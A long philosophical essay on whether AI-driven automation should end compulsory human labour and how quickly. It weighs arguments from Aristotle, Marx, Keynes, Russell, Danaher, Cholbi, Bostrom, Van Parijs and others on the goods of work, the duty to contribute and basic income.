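# Should AI end the need for human labour, and how fast should the shift be?

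## What it would mean to end compulsory labour

Compulsory labour is work that people must do to earn a living or to meet a legal or social duty, rather than work they freely choose. For most of history, nearly everyone did it except a few who lived off the labour of others. The idea that machines might take it over goes back at least to Aristotle, and some companies now plan for this to happen through artificial intelligence (AI). This raises the questions of whether a society in which nobody had to work would be good, and how fast anyone should try to get there.

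Work and employment are different. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, work is roughly any activity aimed at something other people could use or enjoy, paid or not. Employment is one way of organising work, in which a worker sells labour to an employer who sets most of the terms and stands between the worker and the customer. A restaurant owner who cooks, a parent looking after a small child at home and a slave all work without being employed in this sense. Economists use "labour" to mean human effort as an input to production, which is what an employee sells.

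Leisure differs from all of these because no one can do it for another person. Someone else can wash my neighbour's clothes, for example, but no one can sunbathe for him. Machines can likewise take over only activities whose value lies in the product rather than in doing them oneself. Full automation, where machines can do every economically useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people, would therefore leave people plenty to do.

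Full automation would end society's need for human labour, but people would still need a wage unless they had some other claim on what the machines make. Someone who inherits a fortune can already live without a wage, even though society still needs workers. Work is optional when people may work but nobody's living depends on it. A country could have full automation without optional work if the owners of the machines kept the proceeds and everyone else had only labour that no one would buy. It could also have optional work before full automation, for instance by taxing those who chose to go on working to pay everyone a basic income (a regular cash payment with no requirement to work).

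### Three kinds of compulsion

The most common compulsion to work is the need for a wage. An employee can resign, but one without savings has to find another employer soon. In *Capital*, Marx therefore called the labour that capital extracts from workers "forced labour", however freely they seem to sign the contract. Libertarians describe the same contract as a person freely using something she owns, her labour. The two sides disagree about who, if anyone, is to blame for the compulsion, but either way it ends when people have enough to live on from another source.

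Having money does not release a person from a duty to contribute. In his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that everyone consumes what human labour produces and that it is unjust to consume more than one produces. He accepted a duty to work only to that extent. By his reasoning, an heir who does no work is shirking, even without needing a wage. The pressure to contribute may come from neighbours' opinions or from the law, as when a state pays unemployment benefit only to people who look for jobs.

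Conscription goes further, because someone else also chooses the task. Examples range from the military draft to slavery, the extreme case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosophers Cécile Fabre and Lucas Stanczyk for the view that a just society short of workers in health care or education may limit people's choice of job, and perhaps conscript them.

Automation would affect these forms of compulsion very differently. Machines that could nurse and teach would remove the case for drafting nurses and teachers, and they would weaken the duty to contribute, since one person's idleness would no longer make more work for anyone else. But if machines undercut people in every job, people would still need an income and would have no way to earn it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run a start-up that aims to automate all jobs, expect in *Life after work* that full automation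 will make wages collapse, possibly below what it takes to stay alive. They base their optimism on investments, property and government transfers. Without a political settlement about income, automation would therefore replace the most common compulsion, the need to earn a wage, with destitution.

Ending compulsion is also different from ending work, though the two are easily confused in slogans. The anarchist Bob Black opened *The Abolition of Work* (1985) with "No one should ever work", but he defined work as "forced labor, that is, compulsory production". On that definition, voluntary production is a kind of play, and Black wanted a great deal of it. He proposed to scrap most existing jobs as useless, citing a guess by Paul and Percival Goodman that five per cent of the work of their day would cover food, clothing and shelter. People would do the useful remainder for enjoyment, in short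 spells and by turns, as many people enjoy cooking when they have time. He gave machines a modest role, in tiring and dangerous jobs such as mining, because he wanted to do things himself rather than have robots do everything.

A critic later objected that the word "work" can also mean fulfilling work, and Black answered that definitions like his are easy to find. His answer is fair, but it makes the disagreement smaller than it looks, since someone who wants fulfilling work to survive can accept everything he wrote about compulsion. His plan is weaker on drudgery. There he turned to Charles Fourier, the French utopian who thought small children who love filth could clean the toilets, and though Black disowned that example, he had no better one. Limited automation would be enough here, because making work optional requires machines only for the necessary jobs that too few people would volunteer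 for.

### How the goal took shape

In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle imagined tools that did their own work when commanded, or even before. If the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre with no hand to guide them, he wrote, master craftsmen would have no use for servants, nor masters for slaves. He raised this to explain why households own slaves, not to propose an alternative, and a little later he argues that some people are slaves by nature. He immediately added that a shuttle makes something, whereas a slave serves the life of the household, which is "action and not production". On this view, a loom that ran itself would replace weavers well before it replaced attendants.

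In the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 after Marx's death, Marx wrote that the realm of freedom begins only where labour dictated by necessity stops. He thought some necessary labour would always remain, since people in any society have to wrestle with nature and their wants grow along with their means, but that its hours could shrink. If workers need three hours a day to produce what they live on and work another three to produce a surplus, the day is six hours long. If producing what they live on takes nine hours, the same three extra hours make a twelve-hour day. Higher productivity lets society have its surplus in a shorter day, and Marx called a shorter day the basic prerequisite of freedom.

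In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, would be solved or nearly so by about 2030. Capital that grows 2 per cent a year multiplies seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year, so he expected the standard of life in progressive countries to be four to eight times higher by then. He assumed no important wars and no important growth in population. Both assumptions proved badly wrong, but incomes per head in Britain and the United States still reached his predicted range.

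Keynes based his famous fifteen-hour week on people's habit of striving, not on what production would require. He thought everybody would still need "some work" to be contented, and he suggested sharing out whatever remained in three-hour shifts. The fifteen-hour week did not arrive. Full-time American hours had fallen from 69 a week in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and another fall of the same size would have meant 25 by 2030, so fifteen already looks bold. One explanation, in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012), is that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. This accounts for people who could not afford to stop working, but it explains less about well-paid people who could have stopped and still worked full weeks. Keynes's own distinction between absolute needs, which a person can satisfy, and the desire to be ahead of others,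 which has no natural end, may fit them better. On either explanation, a society can grow rich enough to end compulsory labour without doing so.

Russell blamed the belief that work is virtuous. Suppose, he wrote, that pin-makers work eight hours a day and someone doubles their output per hour, at a time when pins are so cheap that hardly anyone will buy more. In a sensible world they would all work four hours, but in the actual one half of them lose their jobs and the other half still work eight. He thought a four-hour day could supply everyone, and pointed to the First World War, when the Allies put millions of people into armies and munitions and unskilled wage-earners lived better than before or since. The wartime example is weaker evidence than he allowed, because a country can put off repairs for four years and make them later. The pin example also doesn't fit most trades, where a lower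 price sells more and displaced workers move to other tasks. In *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Daniel Susskind (2026) attributes two centuries of mistaken alarm to people seeing machines substitute for workers but overlooking how machines also raise demand for the tasks left to people.

In the 2010s a group of "post-work" writers revived the argument and criticised jobs themselves. Kathi Weeks questioned in 2011 why societies treat work as a given. David Frayne contrasted the moral praise of work with how many people experience their jobs, and the historian James Livingston attacked full employment as a policy goal. In 2019 the philosopher John Danaher called the labour market of rich countries "structurally bad", meaning that its faults are getting worse and resist reform. Like Black, most of them object to work as employers now organise it, and would keep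 a lot of activity that an economist would still call work.

In April 2025 three former members of the research group Epoch AI launched Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up. Their launch statement, *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), gave the aim as "the full automation of the economy" and the method as simulated workplaces. In these an AI system practises using a computer, handling long tasks with no clear mark of success, coordinating with others and coping with interruptions, and it learns by trial and error against a score. The founders estimated the market by adding up wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The announcement was heavily criticised online, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* for the magazine *Fortune*. The first target was software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize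 is building digital offices to train AI agents*, and Besiroglu soon clarified that the company was after white-collar jobs and not manual labour that needs robots (dev.ua, 2025). It therefore planned to automate cognitive work, which people do mainly by thinking and communicating, before manual work, which is mainly moving and handling things. One consequence might be a period in which people do physical jobs on the instructions of AI systems. The founders sell the training material that they expect to make this automation possible, which is a reason for caution about their forecasts, though their frankness about collapsing wages is unlikely to help them sell it.

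At the launch they also conceded that AI models were unreliable and went astray in long tasks. That has changed quickly. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, for example by writing, running and correcting code. METR, which tests such systems, grades them by "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes in about half its attempts. METR (2026) reported in January that this measure had been growing exponentially at a steady rate, and more than doubled the number of day-long tasks in its test, from 14 to 31. Early in the year the longest horizon it had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher gave that figure and was already calling month-old forecasts much too conservative. As of December, the strongest agents often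 finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In June Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 stayed focused across millions of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, and that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with a sister model, Mythos 5. It has since released successors to both. All of this work is done at a computer, and robots lag behind.

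### Two questions, kept apart

Keynes's view shows why it is one question whether ending compulsory labour is good and another how fast it should happen. He welcomed abundance but thought "with dread" of ordinary people having to discard, within a few decades, habits bred into them over countless generations. A shift over a few years and a shift over decades lead to the same eventual amount of automation, but they differ in the earnings, health, skills and output that people lose during the transition.

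The speed of job losses can affect how many people are left without work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million workers are displaced, meaning that their jobs disappear, and that the economy can retrain and place one million people a year (its adjustment capacity). If the losses are spread evenly over twenty years, half a million people lose their jobs each year and all of them find new ones. If they are spread over four years, two and a half million people lose their jobs each year, and six million are still without new jobs at the end of the fourth year.

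The sum assumes that there are new jobs to move to. Susskind calls unemployment "frictional" when jobs exist but people cannot take them up because they have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place or cannot see themselves in the role. It is "structural" when there is too little work to go round. He expects any structural unemployment to come through a gradual decline in demand for human work, even though the heads of the large technology companies speak of machines that outperform people at every economic task within five to ten years. If there is too little work, retraining would not lead to jobs, and a slow shift is worth having mainly because it gives a country time to build another way of sharing income. But each year of delay is also another year of compulsory work, without whatever medicines and goods the machines would have made.

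The main worry about the end state is losing the goods of work, meaning what work gives besides pay, such as skill, company and a sense of contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty the fear that a decline of work would take away a central place for goods that belong to human nature. Anyone who holds this view of the end state also has reason to delay the shift.

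| | Fast shift | Slow shift |
|---|---|---|
| **End state good** | Barnett and colleagues: automate all labour "as soon as possible" | Keynes: abundance is welcome and will come gradually, and people should practise the arts of life meanwhile |
| **End state bad** | No defender | Deranty, on the natural reading of his worry: work is too central to human life to let it go |

Black does not fit in this table, since he wanted compulsion ended at once but only a modest role for robots. One cell is empty because few people hurry towards a state they think is bad. That could change if a government that disliked full automation raced for it anyway, fearing that a rival would get there first.

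## Would people live better without compulsory work?

*The desirability of automizing labor* (Waelen, 2025), an overview of recent philosophy, separates the dispute about how to share income fairly when jobs run out from the dispute about what a job has to do with a meaningful life. If everyone had enough to live on whether or not they worked, only the second dispute would remain.

### The case that work is bad

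In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, often in ways they do not notice, and that society should hasten its end. Because he thinks the problems with work are hard to fix, he concludes that people should withdraw from it rather than try to improve it.

In *The Case Against Work*, for The Philosophers' Magazine, he explains that he calls work "structurally" bad because he blames the pattern the whole market has settled into. A café owner who gives her staff fixed hours, for example, may lose out to rivals who call people in only when it is busy. If he blamed only features that some jobs happen to have, a critic could reply that employers might change those features or that workers might find better jobs. Calling work bad by its very nature would be claiming too much, since work as he defines it belongs to the present economy, which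 people could conceivably reorganise.

Danaher's argument depends mostly on the premise that work resists reform, which is open to doubt. American full-time hours fell by about a third in the century to 1930, so working conditions have improved before, even if progress later stalled. Ending compulsory work would also take reform, because people would need another income, and a government strong enough to tax its richest citizens to support everyone could presumably also shorten the working week. Even if employers automate jobs without anyone having to persuade them, as Danaher could answer, providing that income would still require political action. His argument favours ending compulsory work over improving it only if a basic income is easier to win than better jobs, which is far from obvious.

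The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts scepticism about work into four strands, which lead to different conclusions. Some sceptics complain that jobs don't provide the benefits people claim for them. A toll-booth attendant develops few skills beyond tolerating repetition, and Adam Smith feared that splitting production into ever smaller tasks would leave workers as "stupid and ignorant" as people can become. This complaint assumes that the benefits are worth having, so the natural remedy is better jobs. The socialist William Morris drew that conclusion in 1884, when he contrasted work that lightens life with work that offers no hope of rest, a useful product or pleasure in doing it.

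Other sceptics think that one job cannot supply pay, purpose and company together. Teaching, counselling and care for the sick attract people who want meaningful work but are among the worst-paid professions. The psychologist Barry Schwartz argues that money also crowds out people's other motives for working. Good management could ease the tension between pay and purpose but probably not remove it, because the same institution has to provide both. A basic income would do more, since people could then take badly paid jobs they care about without being poor, and this favours making work optional.

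Another complaint is that jobs take more time and money than they appear to. Full-time workers spend 1,500 to 2,500 hours a year on the job, equal to nine to fifteen weeks around the clock, before counting travel and training. Many then pay other people for childcare or repairs that they could have done themselves. These burdens grow with hours, so a shorter week would reduce them. The last argument is that family life, volunteering, religion, friendship and play can give people the same recognition and exercise of skill as a job. Although this doesn't show that work is bad, any defence of ending compulsory labour needs it, because otherwise people would lose those goods along with the work.

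Another objection to compulsory work applies even to pleasant jobs. *Freedom, Desire, and Necessity* discusses an idea, running from Aristotle to Marx, that people are unfree when they have to do something merely as a means to something else. On this view, a well-paid accountant with a kind employer is unfree at work if she would stop tomorrow if she could. A surgeon who needs her salary but would operate anyway is not unfree in this way, because she also chooses the work for its own sake. One difficulty for this view is that parents wash clothes and novelists check proofs merely as means, and few people would call their lives unfree for that reason. But these chores serve projects that people have chosen, whereas the accountant's job may serve nothing she cares about except staying solvent. Better working conditions would not answer this objection. *Post Work Socialism* (2022) contrasts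 basic income with an older socialist view in which people become free by sharing necessary labour willingly, which raises the question of who owes that labour.

### Can people trust their own wish to work?

Most people say they want to work, and governments usually try to give people what they want. In *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi (2018) argues that governments should make an exception for the desire to work. An adaptive preference is one that people form because unjust conditions have narrowed their options. For instance, if a sexist society keeps women out of universities, many women may come not to want to attend, and a government would be wrong to use their indifference as a reason to keep excluding them. Cholbi's argument runs roughly as follows.

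1. People acquire the desire to work under unjust conditions.
2. They find life without work unthinkable for themselves, so they have never really weighed it.
3. Their high opinion of work in general does not fit their low opinion of the jobs they have.
4. Governments should give less weight to desires that people hold in this way.
5. So governments should give less weight to the desire to work.

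He says adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Someone whose favourite coffee shop has closed ought to stop wanting to go there. Adapting becomes a problem when a person changes her mind about what the thing is worth, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides he never liked them.

Cholbi supports the first premise by pointing to pay, compulsion and control. Three-fifths of people in poverty in Britain live in households where someone has a job, and employers monitor staff, test them for drugs and punish some for their politics. He supports the third premise with surveys. In an American survey from 2008, fewer than half of workers were very satisfied with their hours, training, health benefits, pension, retirement age or income, yet 51 per cent were satisfied with their jobs as a whole. In another, of more than 3,000 Americans, two-thirds often worked at high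 speed or to tight deadlines and nearly one in five faced a hostile or threatening workplace, but four in five found their work meaningful in some way. Cholbi thinks only strong social conditioning could produce such a mismatch.

The surveys do not show that. Hours, pensions and health benefits are terms of employment, and the list leaves out skill, company and a sense of contributing. A nurse who is unenthusiastic about her pension can still have good reasons to value her job. Cholbi also mentions that lottery winners and retired people often keep working even though they have little need for the money. This fits badly with his second premise, because these people can afford not to work. He could reply that their culture still makes idleness unthinkable to them, but then it is hard to see what would count as a genuine wish to work.

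If his test discounts the desire to work, it should also discount the desire to stop working. Someone worn out by a miserable job may want never to work again, but she formed that wish under the same unjust conditions, perhaps without ever having seen a good job. I therefore can't treat either the popularity of work or complaints about it as proof of whether people would flourish without it.

Cholbi welcomes a world with less work but wants a gradual approach to it. He expects many people to suffer guilt and lose their sense of identity, so he asks for a "soft landing" in which schools put less stress on careers, people retire earlier, the working week shrinks and welfare stops depending on looking for a job. He wants the shift to be gradual because he thinks such deep attitudes change slowly, not because workers need time to retrain.

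Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, make a related argument from history. In farming societies children often helped from the age of five, because families could not afford to let them be idle. As reapers, steel ploughs and factory machines raised output, families stopped needing children's wages, and people came to see childhood as a time for education and play. Most countries eventually outlawed child labour. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to change attitudes to adult work in the same way, and the law may eventually treat human labour as superfluous or even inhumane.

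The history of child labour shows that a society can come to see an accepted kind of labour as wrong once it is rich enough to do without it. But children had parents who went on earning. Labour also kept children from growing and learning, whereas adults may use in their jobs what they spent years learning. Nor were children left free to do as they liked, because states required them to attend school, which fills the day and provides teachers, companions and steady progress. A ban on adult labour like the one on child labour would also forbid work instead of making it optional. Retirement is a closer parallel, since states already pay older adults who no longer work. But most pensioners have worked for decades, unlike a thirty-year-old who will never have a job.

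### What people might lose

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four goods: excellence, contribution to society, community and recognition. They show that a job can provide some of these without the others. A gravedigger can see that she contributes to society, though she has no colleagues and nobody admires her. Some bankers before the 2008 crash had skill, community and status, but their work was useless or harmful. People who make cheap decorations together may have a strong community and none of the other three goods.

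Gheaus and Herzog argue that most people want these goods, cannot buy them, and have to spend so much time in paid work that they have little chance of finding them elsewhere. They conclude that justice requires a fair distribution of the goods within jobs. They call work a "privileged context" for the goods, a phrase that defenders of work often borrow.

Gheaus and Herzog's argument about the goods of work is about a world in which people have to work, so it gives less support to keeping work compulsory than it seems to. They say that if people worked far fewer hours there would be less reason, if any, to worry about how jobs distribute these goods, and that a basic income would weaken the case further. To use their argument to defend compulsory work, someone would have to show that at least one of the goods is unavailable outside necessary work.

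Excellence probably doesn't depend on having a job, because it takes time and people without jobs would have more of it. Community can survive too, since people achieve things together in orchestras and volunteer lifeboat crews. The philosopher Axel Honneth, however, thinks that recognition for one's achievements depends on work. He may be right about societies that rank people by occupation, but people in a society with few jobs would probably admire other things.

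Contribution is harder to replace. *Good Work*, an essay that criticises Gheaus and Herzog, holds that people mostly want to fulfil themselves through work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. Nobody can contribute alone, because contribution depends on other people needing something. If work became optional but machines could not do everything, volunteers would still have real needs to meet. Under full automation, a gravedigger who insisted on digging would do nothing for the mourners that a machine could not do as well. People could still contribute where it matters who does the thing, such as by visiting a friend in hospital.

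In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt feared something different, a society of labourers without labour. She ranked labour, the endless effort of keeping bodies alive, below making things that last and below speaking and acting with others in public. She thought modern people had come to understand nearly everything they did as labour and had forgotten the higher activities that would make freedom from it worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits her with an objection to the work ethic, that people who see themselves mainly as workers come to treat themselves and others as resources. Her argument depends on a claim about modern culture, which can change. If she was right, that is a reason to teach people other ways to live before the jobs go, so her warning is more useful for deciding how fast the shift should be than whether it should happen.

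Danaher himself raises one of the main worries about automation. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful and that AI opens "achievement gaps" in the workplace. A radiologist who signs off a machine's diagnosis, for example, has achieved less than one who worked it out. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that the claim is ambiguous. It may mean that automation will create some gaps, or that it will reduce people's opportunities for achievement on balance. The first claim is easy to accept but is no reason to keep jobs, since people who lose one chance of achievement may gain others. The second would count in favour of keeping them, but supporting it requires comparing work with everything people might do in their free time.

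Danaher (*In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, 2019) recommends that people withdraw from work into a life more like play, and he defends this against critics who call such a life selfish and impoverished. People can still achieve things in games because players accept obstacles for the sake of overcoming them. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, and a machine that could always hit a hole in one would not spoil her round. Games therefore let people excel, but they do much less to let people contribute, because nobody needs the golfer to get the ball in the hole. A life of play best suits people who care more about doing things well than about being needed.

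### Losing a job and losing every reason to act

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would happen if everything went right with advanced AI. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort serves no practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes this "deep redundancy" from the "shallow redundancy" of a world where machines have only taken over the jobs.

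Someone who has lost only her job still has many practical reasons to act. She has to run if she wants to be fit and study if she wants to speak Spanish. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could make such a life good, with education that prepares people for art, sport, nature, conversation and hobbies. He offers historical precedents. In deep redundancy, even running and studying lose their point, because tiny robots could condition her body while she slept and an AI could edit the Spanish into her brain.

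Bostrom is fairly optimistic about that world too. It could offer intense pleasure and beauty, and AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". He concedes that such lives would lack something on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, because they would not produce any value, but he asks why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against a loss of meaning, and does not defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals. Without these arguments, a reader who thinks being useful is essential to a good life has no reason to change her mind.

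Many objections to ending compulsory labour are really objections to deep redundancy. Full automation concerns economically useful tasks, and a society could accept machine accountants while refusing brain editing. In practice, though, full automation and deep redundancy may be hard to separate. The rewards that Barnett and colleagues hope for include brain augmentation, control over people's genomes and the uploading of minds, which would take a society a long way towards the deep redundancy Bostrom describes. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, one source of meaning Bostrom considers is a "gift of purpose" from a friend who requires you, personally, to do something for them. That works between friends but offers little to a person who wants to be useful to strangers.

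### Lighter work and shared work

The economist David Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, thinks both defenders and critics of work generalise too much about it. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and later Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, call work meaningful. They want plenty of it in the future, with technology helping workers instead of replacing them, and they reject basic income because it pays people without giving them anything to do. Post-work writers such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams call work under capitalism meaningless and want full automation. Spencer would use technology to cut working hours and improve the jobs that remain.

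Spencer's plan does not depend on settling what work is really like, which is an advantage because jobs vary so much. On his view, a machine that takes over the worst hour of a cleaner's day is welcome even if it saves her employer little money. But people on a pleasant fifteen-hour week would still have to work to live, so the objection to compulsion would still apply, though less strongly. Spencer admits that radical change is unlikely because the owners of capital direct the technology. Danaher's premise that work is hard to reform therefore counts against Spencer's plan as well, though no more than against a basic income.

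In *Labor automation for fair cooperation*, the philosopher Denise Celentano (2023) considers the jobs that machines cannot yet do. Even if everyone had an unconditional income, somebody would have to collect the rubbish and care for the sick, and the income would not share out those tasks fairly. She calls this the "somebody's got to do it" problem. It is a serious objection to Danaher's proposal to withdraw from work, which makes sense for everyone only once the necessary work has gone. Celentano doubts that this will happen, and adds that people would probably not want machines to do all teaching and child care even if machines could do it.

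Her own proposal is "fair hybrid cooperation", in which people and machines divide the work so that everybody gets some that is meaningful. She draws on John Rawls, who held that principles of justice apply to a society's basic institutions because they shape people's lives so deeply. The division of labour does so too, and automation changes it, so she argues that fairness should guide automation alongside efficiency. Employers would have to ask whether a new machine hinders workers in pursuing their plans for life. A hospital might buy robots to move linen so that nurses can spend time with patients, even if it would be cheaper to have robots attend to patients and nurses move linen.

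The proposal fits a period in which machines are good at some things and people at others, but it gets harder to defend as machines improve. If a robot would do the nurse's favourite task better, reserving the task for her means worse care for patients. If the robot would do it just as well, she can still enjoy the task, but she is no longer needed for it. AI systems already do much skilled computer work that seemed out of reach when Celentano wrote, so this difficulty may arise sooner in offices than in hospitals. Teaching and care may hold out longer if people still want a human to do them.

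### Who would do the work instead

All of these arguments concern only human lives. *A Solved World* objects that Bostrom never considers how anything other than humans would fare in his utopia. Llorca Albareda (2025) makes this the central problem in *The Ethical Paradox of Automation*. He agrees with Danaher that work is structurally bad, denies that it has any intrinsic goods, and prefers full automation to partial. But he argues that machines could not do every job economically unless they were conscious and highly rational, and that such machines would have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. Full automation would then free people from compulsory work by forcing it on these machines. He concludes that full automation is good for people but morally unacceptable.

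The premise most open to doubt is that full automation requires consciousness. AI systems already write software and do research tasks, and nobody has shown that they are conscious or that consciousness would make them better at this work. Some jobs, such as keeping a lonely person company, might need a being that feels something, but a society could leave those to people and still make work optional. However, there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so a country could build a workforce with moral status without knowing it.

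A defender of automation might add that designers could make machines that enjoy serving. This is close to Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature, except that the designers would have made it true on purpose. Barnett and colleagues promise each person an army of "tireless servants" and compare humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar, who live in comfort while migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce. The comparison is reassuring only if the machines have no interests of their own.

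### Which arguments reach the goal

Several of the arguments for ending compulsory labour support only improving or reducing it. Better jobs would answer the complaint that work is dull, lonely or badly paid, and the hidden costs of work are a reason for shorter hours. Gheaus and Herzog, Spencer and Celentano all argue for improving or sharing work, though Gheaus and Herzog allow that a basic income might be the best way to do it. Danaher's argument supports ending compulsory work only if reforming jobs is harder than replacing wages. Cholbi's argument removes one reason for keeping everybody in work, that people want to work, but does not show that they would be better off without it. The child-labour analogy shows that attitudes can change, which suggests that ending compulsory work is feasible but not that people would live better as a result.

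Two arguments support ending the need to work. One is that work done only to earn a living is unfree, however good the conditions. The other is that pay and purpose conflict as long as people must get both from the same job. Both arguments support making work optional, and neither requires machines that can do everything. People could still choose a job, and others could still need what they do.

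The best opposing arguments apply mainly to full automation, which threatens people's chance to be useful to strangers and may require machine workers whose own interests count morally. So there is a reasonable philosophical case for a society in which machines do the necessary jobs that too few people want and nobody has to work for a living. The case for automating until human effort is useless is much weaker. But a country might not be able to stop before that point, because an employer who can replace a willing worker with a cheaper machine has no reason to consider what the worker loses.

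## Who owes labour, and who holds power when it is not needed?

A person who would live well without a job might still owe it to other people to work. Having a job might also make her safer, if governments and employers treat her decently partly because they need her labour. Neither argument depends on whether work is pleasant, so showing that people could develop skills and find company elsewhere does not answer either one.

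### The duty to contribute

Most defenders of a duty to work appeal to fair play. Cholbi (2018) sets out their argument in *The Duty to Work* before arguing against it. A shoemaker makes more shoes than she can wear and sells the rest to bakers and programmers, who have surpluses of their own. Together they pay for the police, roads and banks that make the trade possible. On this view, someone who draws on all this and adds nothing takes what others worked for and treats those people as tools. So anyone who claims a share and can contribute owes a contribution.

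In an influential modern version of this argument, the political theorist Stuart White (2003) asks every citizen who shares in what society produces to "do her bit", provided that its institutions are fair enough in other ways. Russell asked for more, since he thought it unjust to consume more than one produces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum*, people need not give back in proportion to what they take, and some unpaid care of children and relatives arguably counts. Becker (1980), in *The Obligation to Work*, agreed that people owe socially useful work, but he did not want the law to compel it, as Soviet law did, unless the work repaid some special benefit.

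Much depends on the proviso about fair institutions. Shelby (2012), in *Justice, Work, and the Ghetto Poor*, argues that poor Black Americans in ghettos wrong nobody if they refuse work and live on public funds. He observes that slaves get food and shelter from a slave regime and owe it no labour in return. He compares a government that promises equal opportunity but leaves people with bad schools and discrimination in hiring to a slumlord, and refusing to work to a rent strike. White, in *Three Questions*, accepts that without some minimum of fair distribution the duty to work could oblige disadvantaged people "to cooperate in their own exploitation".

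Shelby's reply exempts only people with a grievance from the duty to work, and only until someone remedies it, so it does not cover a comfortable graduate who would rather go surfing. *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* raises a separate complaint about consistency. It argues that the rule that people who do not work shall not eat is fair only if it applies to everyone, and that most industrial societies exempt the owners of property.

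Cholbi argues that almost nobody has a duty to work. He accepts the fair-play argument but thinks the duty applies only to workers whose work does more good than harm, leaves them better off and covers their basic needs. He believes few jobs meet all three conditions. Some produce nothing of value, others do harm, such as selling tobacco, and half of American jobs paid $18 an hour or less when he wrote. He adds that workers have little power to change this, and that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot.

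His evidence on useless jobs is thin. He asks readers to imagine one strike by teachers and sanitation workers and another by marketing directors and network architects, and to consider which would get more sympathy. But if the network failed, the public would probably see that network architects are useful. His pay figure also counts each wage separately, although many low earners live with another earner. And he concedes that paediatricians have the duty, so even on his own account it still applies to people whose work is useful and well paid.

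### Surfers and shares

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs took up the harder case of people who would rather surf than work. John Rawls had suggested counting extra leisure as income, so that people who surf all day off Malibu would have no claim on public money. Van Parijs replied in a 1991 article, reprinted in part in Widerquist (2013), *Basic Income*. He imagines two people of equal talent, Crazy, who wants to work long hours for a high income, and Lazy, who wants to take it easy. Each has a right to half the land, and Crazy would like to use all of it. If each half rented for $10,000 a year (an invented figure), Crazy would owe $20,000 for all the land, minus $10,000 for her own share. Lazy would get the remaining $10,000, and Van Parijs argues that he could live on it without taking anything Crazy had a right to keep.

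Real economies have too little inherited wealth for this to go far. Van Parijs put bequests and gifts at 10 to 15 per cent of national income, and expected a basic income funded from them to be well below that. He therefore counted jobs as assets too. Employers often pay more than they need to fill a post, because replacing staff is expensive or because well-paid staff work harder. Good jobs are then scarce, like land, and a tax on wages shares out the excess pay. He concluded that people with attractive jobs, like himself, take more than their share, and that the surfers do not.

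White objected that land can bring in rent without its owner working, whereas a job pays only the person who does it. *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* reports that he conceded that a basic income funded from natural resources and past wealth largely escapes the charge of exploiting workers, but doubted that it would be enough to live on. He has since moved some way towards his opponents, and in *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* he finds that three replies to his objection, one of them about inherited assets, together make a powerful case. Elizabeth Anderson's criticism of Van Parijs, which Widerquist summarises, is harder to answer while money is short. She thinks he gives the freedom to be idle the same weight as more important freedoms, such as freedom from disease, and a country that cannot afford both should presumably pay for clinics first.

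Full automation would undermine both of White's reasons. If machines did everything useful, nearly all income would come from land, machines and other property, the sources he allowed people to share without working. Whether the shares would be large enough is a question for economic models. There would also be no workers left to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ten people who land on an island and find a factory with ten machines. Each gets one, and one of them, Drew, rents his out and lives on the proceeds. Critics object that Drew contributes nothing, since without him the others could have run his machine and kept the rent. That complaint has force because they work and he does not. If the machines ran themselves, nobody would have to work to support Drew.

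However, the islanders found their machines, whereas a company that builds a million robots can say it made them. Its critics can answer that it relied on knowledge and materials that belonged to everyone. The dispute is then about how much tax the company owes and no longer about who should work. People would still have other duties, such as looking after their children or taking some part in public life. Shelby suggests that people who feel grateful to their country could repay it by trying to make it more just, which takes effort but not employment.

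### The jobs machines cannot do yet

Before full automation, some necessary work will still need people, much of it physical. *Productive Justice* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, says that justice plausibly requires a society to produce services such as medical care, which needs doctors and nurses as well as drugs and buildings. Stanczyk's *From Each* (2012) also includes police protection, education and legal representation. Celentano's "somebody's got to do it" problem therefore covers these services as well as drudgery.

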